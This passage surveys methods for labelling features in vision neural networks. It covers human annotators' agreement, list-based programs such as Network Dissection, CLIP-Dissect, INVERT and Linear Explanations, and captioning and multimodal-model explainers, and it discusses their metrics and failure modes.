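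The researchers averaged the embeddings of the words in each description, leaving out common words such as "the", and calculated the cosine similarity between different workers' averages. Agreement was higher for the longer descriptions, rising from 0.34 to 0.46 for one feature connected with the malinois, a breed of sheepdog. Some of this increase is probably real, because people who write more have more chances to mention the same thing.

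But averaging more words can raise the similarity even when two descriptions have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each word's embedding has a part common to all words, with squared length a, and a random part with average squared length r. Averaging n words reduces the random part to r/n, so two unrelated descriptions have a typical similarity of about:

a/(a + r/n)

For example, with the invented values a = 0.1 and r = 0.9, this is 0.18 for two-word descriptions and 0.47 for eight-word descriptions. Short and long descriptions therefore need separate baselines.

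Singla and colleagues also published five examples of features that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult. The average agreement between the long descriptions was 0.42 in both sets, so the measure did not distinguish the easy features from the difficult ones, although ten selected examples can't establish a general rule.

A much larger collection followed in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). This dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, contains about 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 features from seven networks and was used to train MILAN, a model that writes descriptions. Three Mechanical Turk workers described each feature from its 15 top-activating images, with the active regions highlighted. They had to summarize everything in these regions in one sentence and were told that the regions might show several different things. Workers first had to pass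 a short test by choosing the best descriptions for two other neurons. They usually took about 30 seconds per feature and earned $0.08 for each.

The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which matches each word in one description to the most similar word in the other, using embeddings that depend on context:

| Network | Purpose | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
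| AlexNet | Classification | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | Image generation | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO | Learning without labels | 0.23 | (not included) |

These scores look very low, but they are hard to interpret. Raw BERTScores are usually high even for unrelated English sentences, so the researchers probably used a common rescaled version in which random sentence pairs score around 0. If so, the annotators' descriptions were more alike than random sentences are. But descriptions of different features probably would be too, because they have a similar form and often mention the same kinds of objects. We therefore can't tell from the scores how often two annotators had the same hypothesis, and a lower score for ResNet-152 could reflect either less coherent images or more varied wording.

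### Causes of disagreement

The published examples are more informative than the averages because we can use them to examine why people disagreed. Sometimes only the wording differs. For one AlexNet feature in MILANNOTATIONS, one annotator wrote "the legs of animals" and another wrote "legs of birds and animals", but the two phrases would select nearly the same photographs. Researchers can avoid counting most of these differences as disagreement by comparing which new images each description fits, instead of comparing the words.

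Differences in how generally annotators describe a feature are informative. Annotators described one ResNet-152 feature as "brown snakes", "long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals". A garden hose would fit the second description but not the first. The images were evidently consistent with both narrow and broad hypotheses, and someone who keeps only one of the phrases loses that information.

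People also attend to different regions. In the bird study, a group that one annotator called "eye" overlapped with groups that another called "head", "eye" and "head and wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that some annotators named only the brightest part of the heatmap while others included dimmer parts. Clearer instructions could remove this disagreement. But if the feature activates strongly only when both the head and the wing are present, annotators who name just one of them are each partly right.

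Two properties can also occupy the same region of an image. People described one neuron in the fourth layer of the scene network as a detector for windows, while the program labelled it with the texture "chequered". A more precise heatmap would not show which description is right, but testing the neuron on an image of a chequered tablecloth might.

Some descriptions are about the method that produced the images. Workers in the 2020 study wrote "psychedelic colors" and "rainbow hued circle", which probably refer to the strange colours in the altered copies. Such descriptions are noise, although they can show researchers that their display is distracting people.

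Missing expertise has a similar effect to a difference in generality, but it reflects the annotators more than the feature. For a feature connected with sea cucumbers, workers wrote "tube", "tubular sea creature" and "tubular organism belly". A marine biologist might have recognized the animal. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues recruited people without special knowledge to reduce bias, but people can't use a name they don't know. An expert's answer isn't necessarily better, since the feature might respond to any spotted tube. Borowski and colleagues found that experts in neural networks did no better than laypeople, but this doesn't show whether knowing the subject of the photographs would help.

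Disagreement between annotators may be the best clue that a feature is polysemantic. Three annotators described another ResNet-152 feature as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". Keeping only the words that all three used would leave "plaid shirts" and lose the trees. Combining the descriptions gives a more complete hypothesis, but that hypothesis may include mistakes, so each part needs its own test.

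Annotators may also list separate objects when a feature responds to a single property those objects share. One annotator described an AlexNet feature as "whiskers of animals and flowers", while another wrote "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The feature could respond to two unrelated objects or to one pattern that appears in both. Testing it on a drawing of radiating lines, with no whiskers or petals, would help distinguish these possibilities.

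### Agreement without accuracy

Adding more annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it doesn't correct errors caused by the images. If every photograph of a dog in snow also contained a sled, all the annotators might write "sled".

Even with a good shared name for a feature, people may not predict its activations well. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked participants to describe two sparse autoencoder features from a model that processed bird photographs. For each feature, participants saw five top-activating images, each divided into 16 squares with activation scores of 0, 1 or 2. They then predicted the scores for 10 new images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which left 16 of 21 participants.

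Most of the 16 participants named one feature "branches" and the other "water". The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.51 for branches (standard deviation between participants 0.15) and 0.63 for water (0.31). People who used similar names therefore made very different predictions, especially for water. One participant wrote that the difference between scores of 0 and 1 was clear, but the differences between higher scores were not.

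Some of the errors may have come from inattention, because the task took 25 minutes on average and required 320 predictions. But the amount of detail in people's descriptions also seemed to matter. In six of the 20 test images, the feature was inactive everywhere, and seven participants recognized all or almost all of these cases. Chiaburu and colleagues read the descriptions and found that these seven had written more detailed ones than the rest. With only two features and 16 people, this is suggestive at best, but it illustrates how people can use the same noun for a feature and still have different ideas about when it activates.

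### Images that would settle the disagreement

All three labels for the feature that responds to dogs in snow fit every top-activating photograph, so showing people more of them won't help. To choose between the labels, we need images that fit some of them but not others. The table also includes a polysemantic alternative, "dog or snow". The annotators who wrote "dog" and "snow" might each have identified part of it.

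| New photograph | "dog" | "snow" | "dog in snow" | "dog or snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Snow without a dog | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Dog in snow | Active | Active | Active | Active |

If the feature stays inactive for both dogs on grass and snow without dogs, "dog in snow" is the only label in the table that fits. If both activate it, "dog or snow" fits. Combining the annotators' words into "dogs and snow" would not have distinguished these cases, because the phrase could mean that the feature needs both or that each is enough.

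The researcher should use several photographs of each kind, since a particular dog might be too small or face the wrong way. The researcher should also record how strongly the feature activates, because the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs could appear to be a snow detector at a high cutoff and a detector of either snow or dogs at a lower one. If "dog in snow" passes, photographs of a fox in snow and a dog on white sand would test whether the feature requires both a dog and snow.

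## How does a program choose a label from a fixed list?

Three people can name the same feature in three different ways. A program that searches a fixed list of labels gives the same answer every time it runs on the same images, and it attaches a score to that answer. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write most such programs in one form:

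best label = the label c on the list that maximizes sim(f, c)

Here f is the feature's activations on the probing set, c is the images or pixels that the label fits, and sim measures how well f and c match. Yan and colleagues point out that choosing a label this way reverses ordinary training, which starts from labels and searches for a network that matches them. The programs differ in who or what determines where a label fits, and in how they calculate sim.

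### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on people's judgments of where a label fits. The researchers merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden. People had outlined most of the objects, parts and materials in these images, while scene and texture labels cover whole images. The researchers also gave every pixel one of 11 colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

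The program handles each channel of a convolutional network as follows:

1. It runs the network on every image and records the channel's grid of activations.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. It compares the marked pixels with the pixels of each of 1,197 labels, using intersection over union: IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both).
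5. It chooses the label with the highest IoU and accepts it if the IoU is above 0.04.

Both pixel counts are totals over the dataset, leaving out images that have no labels of the relevant category.

The cut-off of 0.04 is very low. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each region overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues found that a different cut-off changes how many channels get a label but not the order of the networks they compared. The cut-off is therefore adequate for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that any single label is correct.

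The fixed threshold also rules out some labels. Since the program marks about 0.5% of all pixels, a colour that covers 20% of them can't have an IoU above 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, even if every marked pixel has that colour. No colour that covers more than an eighth of the dataset can reach the IoU required for a label.

An automatic score made new experiments practical. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of them that carried the same information, the program found 80% fewer different labels. This suggests that a random direction in the layer is usually harder to name than an individual channel. But raters accepted only 71% of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, well below the figures for human descriptions.

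### Formulas built from several labels

A single label can't describe a polysemantic feature. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore extended the search to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. The program finds these formulas by beam search. It first scores each label on its own by IoU and keeps the 10 best. It then joins each of these to every other label in every permitted way, scores the results, and again keeps the 10 best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

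For one channel of ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify scenes, the program found this formula:

(water OR river) AND NOT blue

OR combines the pixels labelled "water" with those labelled "river", and AND NOT removes the blue ones. Network Dissection gave another channel the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of 10 labels, including baseball stadiums, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, reached 0.17. The channel seems to respond to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was much too narrow.

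Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen channels. They judged that 69% of the channels had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some formulas listed seemingly unrelated objects because Broden had no label for what they shared. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, all contained vertical rails.

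The formulas apply to individual pixels, so AND has a narrower meaning than in English. No pixel belongs to both a dog and the snow around it, so "dog AND snow" would match nothing and couldn't describe a feature that responds only to dogs in snow. The program could express this combination only if one of the labels covered the whole image, as scene labels do.

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards labels that score poorly alone but would be useful in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU up to a given length. With Broden's labels and a maximum length of three, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the channels they tested in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Where the results differed, the average IoU rose only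 from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, and by less in the other two networks.

A formula can also include conditions that the images never test. For one channel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset contains no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't show whether the channel ignores them, as this formula implies. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This formula has the same score but applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

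### An image-text model in place of hand labels

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work, and each new label requires another pass through the photographs. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids this by using CLIP to score how well each word on a list fits each probing image. The list is usually the 20,000 most common English words. The images need no labels, and adding a word only requires editing a text file.

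The program then ranks the words with a function called SoftWPMI:

score(t) = Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t)

The sum covers the feature's 100 top-activating images. CLIP's scores determine p(t|x), the probability of word t for image x, and these probabilities add up to 1 across all the words. The weight m(x) falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The sum is high if the word fits nearly all of these images. The last term, p(t), is how well the word fits the top images of all the neurons in the layer on average, so subtracting its logarithm penalizes words that would suit almost any neuron.

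The weights prevent one odd image from ruling out a good word. If a word doesn't fit the top image at all, the score falls by log(1/0.002), or about 6.2. With a weight of exactly 1, the penalty would have no limit.

The program's accuracy depends heavily on which function it uses to compare words with neurons. In the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, each neuron stands for a known category, so researchers can check the program's label against that category. With the 1,000 category names as the list, SoftWPMI chose the right name for 95.0% of the neurons in ResNet-50. Cosine similarity, which compares a word's scores with the neuron's activations over all the images, chose the right name for only 15.9%. Hidden neurons are harder to label, because the right label may not be on the list or may not exist.

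For hidden neurons, crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each label matched the neuron's 10 top-activating images. The labels averaged 3.57 over two networks, clearly above the 2.61 for random labels but by less than one point. The workers saw no other images, so the ratings measure only recall.

CLIP-Dissect doesn't use the location of the activation within the image, and it sometimes names an object instead of the property the neuron responds to. It labelled one neuron in an early layer "zebra" when the neuron was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when the better label was probably "blue". But it is fast. On the same hardware, it labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours and Compositional Explanations took far more than 14 hours.

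### Ranking images by activation

INVERT uses labels for whole images and needs neither outlines nor a second model. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, score a label by a statistic called AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the label activates the feature more than a randomly chosen image without it:

AUC = (pairs in which the labelled image has the higher activation) / (all pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled image)

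A label unrelated to the feature has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it doesn't require a cutoff for "active". INVERT can also combine labels into formulas by beam search. Its labels describe whole images, so "dog AND snow" means that an image contains both a dog and snow.

AUC falls very little when a label is too narrow. For example, the feature that responds to dogs in snow is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs. Suppose the other 9,900 rank below these in random order. "Dog" fits the 100 active photographs and 400 others, so its AUC is (100 × 1 + 400 × 0.5)/500 = 0.6. "Husky in snow" fits only 40 of the active photographs, but its AUC is about 0.997 because those 40 rank above nearly all the photographs it doesn't fit. "Dog in snow" fits all 100 active photographs, and its AUC is only slightly higher, at 1.

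Bykov and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks, where the label with the highest AUC was usually a single category that covered few images. They therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that the label must fit, so the user has to decide how much precision to give up for coverage. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a formula naming three kinds of large vehicle covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, the program returned a broader formula about motor vehicles and public transport, which covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

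AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another, so INVERT can also report a p-value. This helps rule out labels unrelated to the feature, but a small p-value for the best label is convincing only after correcting for the number of labels the program tried. Bykov and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet categories and 473 broader ones. Even for a feature with random activations, about 74 of these 1,473 labels would pass a test at the usual 5% level.

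INVERT identified the right category for 73% to 87% of the neurons in the last layers of three ImageNet classifiers, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. On two networks trained to outline objects, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. Choosing labels by overlap with labelled regions therefore works well when the network's task is to mark regions.

### Weighted sums over the whole activation range

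Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect describe only a feature's highest activations, which account for little of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 100 images, the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted on average for 0.3% of a feature's effect in the first layer of ResNet-50 and 2.0% in the last group of layers. The more active half of the images accounted for only 77%. These figures add up the sizes of all changes in the network's accuracy and error, whether helpful or harmful, so many tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. They are good evidence that a description of the top images is incomplete, but not that every weak activation has a meaning worth naming.

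Oikarinen and Weng's alternative, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ · P(concept 2 | image) + …

For example, 3 × "snow" + 1 × "dog" predicts a high activation for snow and a lower one for dogs. Neither a single label nor a formula of AND, OR and NOT could express this difference in strength.

The program first needs the probability that each concept is present in each image. One version uses the dataset's own labels, so the probabilities are 0 or 1. The other uses SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and adjusts the scores to match human labels as closely as possible. The SigLIP version's list has 8,438 concepts.

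The program then finds the weights in two stages. It uses 70% of the probing images for fitting, 10% for choosing concepts and 20% for the final test. In the first stage, it gives every concept a weight by minimizing

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ · (0.005 · Σw² + 0.99 · Σ|w|)

The penalty on Σ|w| pushes most weights to zero, but usually leaves more concepts than a person could read. In the second stage, the program builds a short description one concept at a time. At each step, it refits the sum separately with each of the 10 unused concepts that have the largest weights, and keeps the one that most improves the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It stops at 10 concepts, or earlier if no concept improves the correlation by more than 0.02.

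The resulting description covers the full range of activations. For the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, Linear Explanations found both concepts, while the older methods described only the images that activated it most.

However, a weighted sum can't accurately describe a feature that activates only when two things appear together. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 photographs contain dogs, 500 contain snow and 100 contain both, and that the feature's activation is 1 on those 100 and 0 on all others. The best weights for "dog" and "snow" are both 1/6. The sum predicts 0.33 for a dog in snow and 0.17 for each of the 800 photographs with only one of the two, where the true activation is 0. The list would need a concept such as "dog in snow" to describe this feature accurately.

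### Longer descriptions and higher scores

Letting a program use more concepts in a description can't lower its best score on the probing set, because the shorter descriptions remain available. In Mu and Andreas's experiment, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to 10. A fair comparison between methods must therefore account for description length.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) separated short descriptions from long ones. They used SigLIP to predict activations from each description, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The table gives the average correlations for a late layer of ResNet-50. Compositional Explanations is the version of Network Dissection that produces longer descriptions.

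| Method | One concept | Several concepts | Concepts in the longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.140 | 3 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.234 | More than 1 |
| Linear Explanations (dataset labels) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 4.4 on average |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.377 | 4.7 on average |

CLIP-Dissect, which gives only one concept, scored 0.190. Much of the advantage of Linear Explanations on this network therefore comes from its longer explanations. With one concept and dataset labels, Linear Explanations did slightly worse than INVERT. On a vision transformer under the same conditions, it scored 0.270 and INVERT scored 0.134, so fitting the whole range can help even without longer explanations.

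The SigLIP version also benefits from being judged by a model of the same family. When Oikarinen and Weng predicted the activations with a CLIP model instead, its score fell from 0.377 to 0.296, which was still the highest. Even a score of 0.377 means that the description accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activations (0.377² ≈ 0.14).

More concepts don't guarantee a better description. *Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a separate formula for each, using 15 concepts in total. It scored only 0.151 in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison, partly because Broden lacks many of the animal species that an ImageNet classifier distinguishes.

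Length also makes a chance fit more likely. For a measure such as the share of images on which the label and the feature agree, Yan and colleagues bound the error for all candidates at once by

√(log(2K/δ) / (2n))

where K is the number of candidates, n is the number of images and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10,000 images and a risk of 5%, the bound is 0.023 for 1,198 single labels. Those labels can form about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and the bound for these is 0.037. Keeping it at 0.023 would take about 2.5 times as many images. This is a moderate cost, and held-out images can reveal whether a long formula fitted by luck.

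Readers' ability to use long explanations may be a tighter limit. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to find concepts from an explanation in photographs. Participants recognized 72% of the concepts present when the explanation had 8 concepts, but only 57% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. These explanations were for a network's final predictions, and a reader comparing hundreds of features would probably want much shorter ones. Researchers usually limit formulas to about three concepts. Linear Explanations instead adds a concept only when it improves the correlation enough, so simple neurons get short descriptions. In the vision transformer, descriptions averaged under two concepts.

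### Missing labels and unsuitable photographs

A program that must choose from a list will return the nearest available label when the right one is missing. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows. Their list had no label for shop windows, so the program returned "trade name" and several synonyms. They added the missing concepts to the list, using a model that can outline any object a user names, and got a formula with a higher IoU. The user still had to look at the images to notice the problem.

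A longer list doesn't always help. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced their 8,438 concepts with 20,000 common English words, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.377 to 0.356. The longer list may have lacked precise terms, such as the names of ImageNet categories.

The probing set matters as much as the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons of one network, using two parts of Broden as probing sets. For 60 of the neurons, the two sets produced very different labels. One neuron got the label "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. The sets contain very different images. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Some of the neurons may be polysemantic, but the label from one set usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other.

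A high score doesn't rule out this problem. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird classifier on photographs of everyday scenes because these had hand-drawn labels. The labels for the highest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22, both far above Network Dissection's cut-off. The neurons may really have been active on those objects, but the labels don't help explain how the network recognizes birds. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probing images similar to those the network was trained on.

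Features that are rarely active need especially large probing sets, because when the bound applies to the share of active images that a label fits, n in its formula is the number of active images, not the size of the whole set. Yan and colleagues call this share precision instead of recall, because they treat the feature as a detector for the label. With 100 active photographs and 1,198 labels, the bound is 0.23, which is too wide to separate many competing labels. Yan and colleagues propose repeating the search on random resamples of the probing set and reporting a set of possible labels instead of one. This shows which labels depend on a few photographs, but not whether the whole collection is unsuitable, because every resample comes from the same collection.

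### Use as baselines

Programs that search a list take little compute and give repeatable results, so researchers still use them as baselines for newer methods. Some recent work removes the fixed list. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to improve a label over several rounds, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models produce better labels when also given contrasting images.

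A new result is less impressive if the baseline is weak. Network Dissection is a weak baseline for an ImageNet classifier because of the species missing from Broden, though it might do better on a network trained to recognize scenes. Linear Explanations is a stronger baseline. Even when limited to one concept, it came first in Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 crowd comparison, ahead of two methods that use language models to write descriptions.

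## How does a model write a description from example images, and what misleads it?

A program that chooses descriptions from a list can't describe a feature correctly if the right phrase isn't on it. A model that writes its own text avoids this problem, but it usually works from a few images and has to infer which of their shared properties activates the feature. If every photograph contains a dog, snow and a sled, the model, like a human explainer, can't determine from these images alone which of them the feature responds to. Researchers have tried to make this easier by choosing the images more carefully, hiding parts of them, or not using images at all.

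### A captioner trained on human descriptions

MILAN, the system introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, starts from a feature's 15 top-activating images, with the active regions marked. It looks for the phrase d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions, E:

pmi(d, E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the feature. MILAN estimates both with models trained on MILANNOTATIONS, the collection of about 60,000 human descriptions. It uses an image captioner adapted to describe several regions at once for p(d | E), and a small language model trained only on the text for p(d).

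Subtracting log p(d) favours specific phrases, because people use general ones whatever the images show. Suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 for a set of images and "dogs in snow" 0.05. An ordinary captioner would choose "animals". But if people use "animals" for 5% of all features and "dogs in snow" for 0.05%, the images make "animals" only twice as likely as usual and "dogs in snow" 100 times as likely. The pointwise mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.7 for "animals" and log 100 ≈ 4.6 for "dogs in snow".

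At full strength, this correction also penalizes common words such as "the", and the phrases stop sounding like English. MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by 0.2 and uses the formula only to rank 50 candidates that already have a high probability under the captioner. In the example, "dogs in snow" still scores higher, but only narrowly, at −1.5 against −1.7.

On four networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions had BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38 when compared with the human ones. The captioner alone scored 0.27 to 0.34, and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN's scores are higher than the 0.17 to 0.27 that the annotators of these networks reached with each other, but this comparison is rough, because a phrase compared with three human descriptions may have more chances to match. A model can also score well by writing typical phrases that slightly resemble many descriptions. In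 an extreme case, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that giving every feature the description "depictions" matched MILANNOTATIONS more closely than any real method they tried. They concluded that the dataset was unreliable as an answer key.

MILAN's published errors are more informative than its average scores. It labelled one feature "noodle dishes" even though the images included brass instruments, and gave a feature for sea life the vague label "similar color patterns". For a feature an annotator had called "the crowd", it wrote "athletes", describing the rest of the picture instead of the marked region. Much newer models make the same kind of mistake.

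Even imperfect descriptions can help researchers find features to inspect. The MILAN researchers searched for words such as "face" and "nose" in descriptions of features from 12 networks trained on photographs with blurred faces, then checked the matches by hand. They found 142 features that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Checking by hand quickly removes false matches, but the search misses face features with wrong descriptions.

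### Captions summarized by a language model

MILAN depends on human descriptions of other networks, which are expensive to collect. Bai and colleagues avoided this training by connecting several general-purpose models. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, has five steps:

1. It crops the most active regions from the top-activating images, adds the crops to the probing set, and selects the images and crops with the highest activations.
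2. BLIP, an image captioner, writes a caption for each one.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the captions and writes five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws 10 images for each candidate, and the network under study processes them.
5. The program chooses a candidate whose images activate the feature strongly and resemble the original top-activating images.

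The language model receives captions instead of the images, so it can't recover anything the captions leave out. A caption for a photograph of a husky will probably mention the dog and the snow, but not the direction of an edge or the texture of the fur.

Crowd workers rated Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions of 800 ResNet-50 neurons 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. They chose its description as the best of the four 51% of the time. But they judged each description against only 10 top-activating images, which Describe-and-Dissect had selected. The ratings therefore measure recall, and the choice of images may favour Describe-and-Dissect.

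This also makes the last two steps hard to assess. Bai and colleagues added them to distinguish what a feature detects from what merely accompanies it in the probing set. In a separate comparison with 400 ratings, these steps raised the average only from 3.84 to 3.97, but ratings based on top-activating images alone could easily miss the improvement the steps were meant to bring.

A better explainer also doesn't fix an unsuitable probing set. When Bai and colleagues applied the method to a satellite image classifier, the most common label in one layer was "fishing", given to 42% of the neurons. The label may have come from everyday photographs they had included in the probing set. Removing all these neurons didn't change the classifier's accuracy on any type of land, so the label is probably little help in understanding how the classifier works.

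### Labels from a multimodal model

Multimodal language models accept images directly, so the intermediate captions are no longer needed. Researchers now usually give such a model a set of images and ask what they have in common, as Karmacharya and colleagues did with GPT-5.5. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice and arrangement of those images affect the labels.

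The researchers used three collections of images: computer-generated faces, slides of tissue from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. A vision model summarized each whole image as a single list of numbers, and the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists for each collection. Each feature therefore has one activation per image and no heatmap. The explainer, GPT-4.1, received some images that activated the feature and some that did not, and had to name the visual concept present only in the first group. The researchers repeated the face experiments with Qwen3-VL, a smaller model with public weights.

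To score a label, the researchers gave it to GPT-4.1 with up to 100 images that activated the feature and 100 that did not, none of which had been used to write the label. GPT-4.1 judged whether the concept was present in each image, and the researchers compared its answers with the feature's activations. This tests whether the label predicts when the feature activates on new images.

Meissen and colleagues report the result as F1, but some of their features have an F1 below both precision and recall, which is impossible under the usual definition, the harmonic mean of the two. The figures fit an average of two F1 scores, one for finding the active images and one for finding the inactive ones. On this measure, random guessing scores about 50%, and answering "present" every time scores 33%, compared with 67% on the usual F1.

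#### The number and layout of examples

Labels for the face features scored 48.2%, no better than guessing, when written from one example, and 60.9% when written from 24. The same change raised scores from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images. About two thirds to three quarters of each gain came from going from one example to four. Going from 8 to 16 raised the score for faces by only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6 that the researchers considered detectable. That threshold accounts for the random choice of test images but not for the choice of examples given to the explainer.

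The best layout depended on the image collection. For faces, showing active images in one grid and inactive images in another worked better than showing each image separately (59.9% versus 56.1%). For tissue and satellite images, separate images worked better, by about 1.7 points for both. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids help with faces because the faces are aligned, so the explainer can compare the same position across many pictures. Satellite images have no corresponding positions.

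#### Extreme and moderate activations

The researchers also varied how strongly the active examples activated the feature. The percentiles in the table are among active images only:

| Active images given to GPT-4.1 | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 80th percentile | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
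| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

Strong activations gave better labels for faces, but using only the most extreme examples for tissue and satellite images put the score about six points below its best value.

One reason is that the most extreme images in a real collection are often oddities. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for hypochromasia (unusually pale staining). Such a feature may activate most strongly on an empty slide, which is paler than any tissue. An explainer given only these extreme images may well write "blank slide", which doesn't describe the pale tissue in most of the images that activate the feature. A program generated the faces within fixed limits, so that collection has no equivalent of an empty slide.

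Another reason is that the most extreme images may be so similar that they share many properties besides the relevant one. Choosing the most similar images from among the strongest, as an earlier method did, scored about the same as using the most extreme images. Many studies still show the explainer only the images with the highest activations, but these results suggest that a random sample from the upper half would often be a better default for real photographs.

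#### Inactive images for contrast

Inactive images, which don't activate the feature, should help an explainer rule out irrelevant properties. Meissen and colleagues compared choosing these images at random with two methods meant to find ones more similar to the active images.

For the first, they took the vision model's summary z of an active image and changed it just enough to give the feature a low activation a*:

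z* = z + (a* − a(z)) · v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the feature's direction and a(z) is the original activation along it. They then searched the collection for the real image closest to z*, measuring distance either between the summaries or between the activations of all features. They also used the formula to create two versions of the summary, one with a high activation and one with a low activation. An image generator then drew a picture from each version. Ideally, the two pictures differed only in the relevant property.

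| Inactive images | Faces (GPT-4.1) | Faces (Qwen3-VL) | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest by summary | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Synthetic | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

For faces, synthetic pairs gave the best labels with GPT-4.1 but came second to random images with Qwen3-VL. They did much worse on the other collections. The researchers attribute this to the type of concept. A generator can remove glasses without changing the rest of the face, but removing "open water" from a satellite image means replacing most of the picture, and it isn't clear with what. The quality of the generator may also matter, because both pictures in a pair are synthetic, so a poor generator makes the active examples worse too.

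With GPT-4.1, using real nearest neighbours as the inactive images gave worse labels than using no inactive images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images which differ only in the relevant property are rare. The nearest available image probably differs in several other ways, and the explainer may name one of those differences instead.

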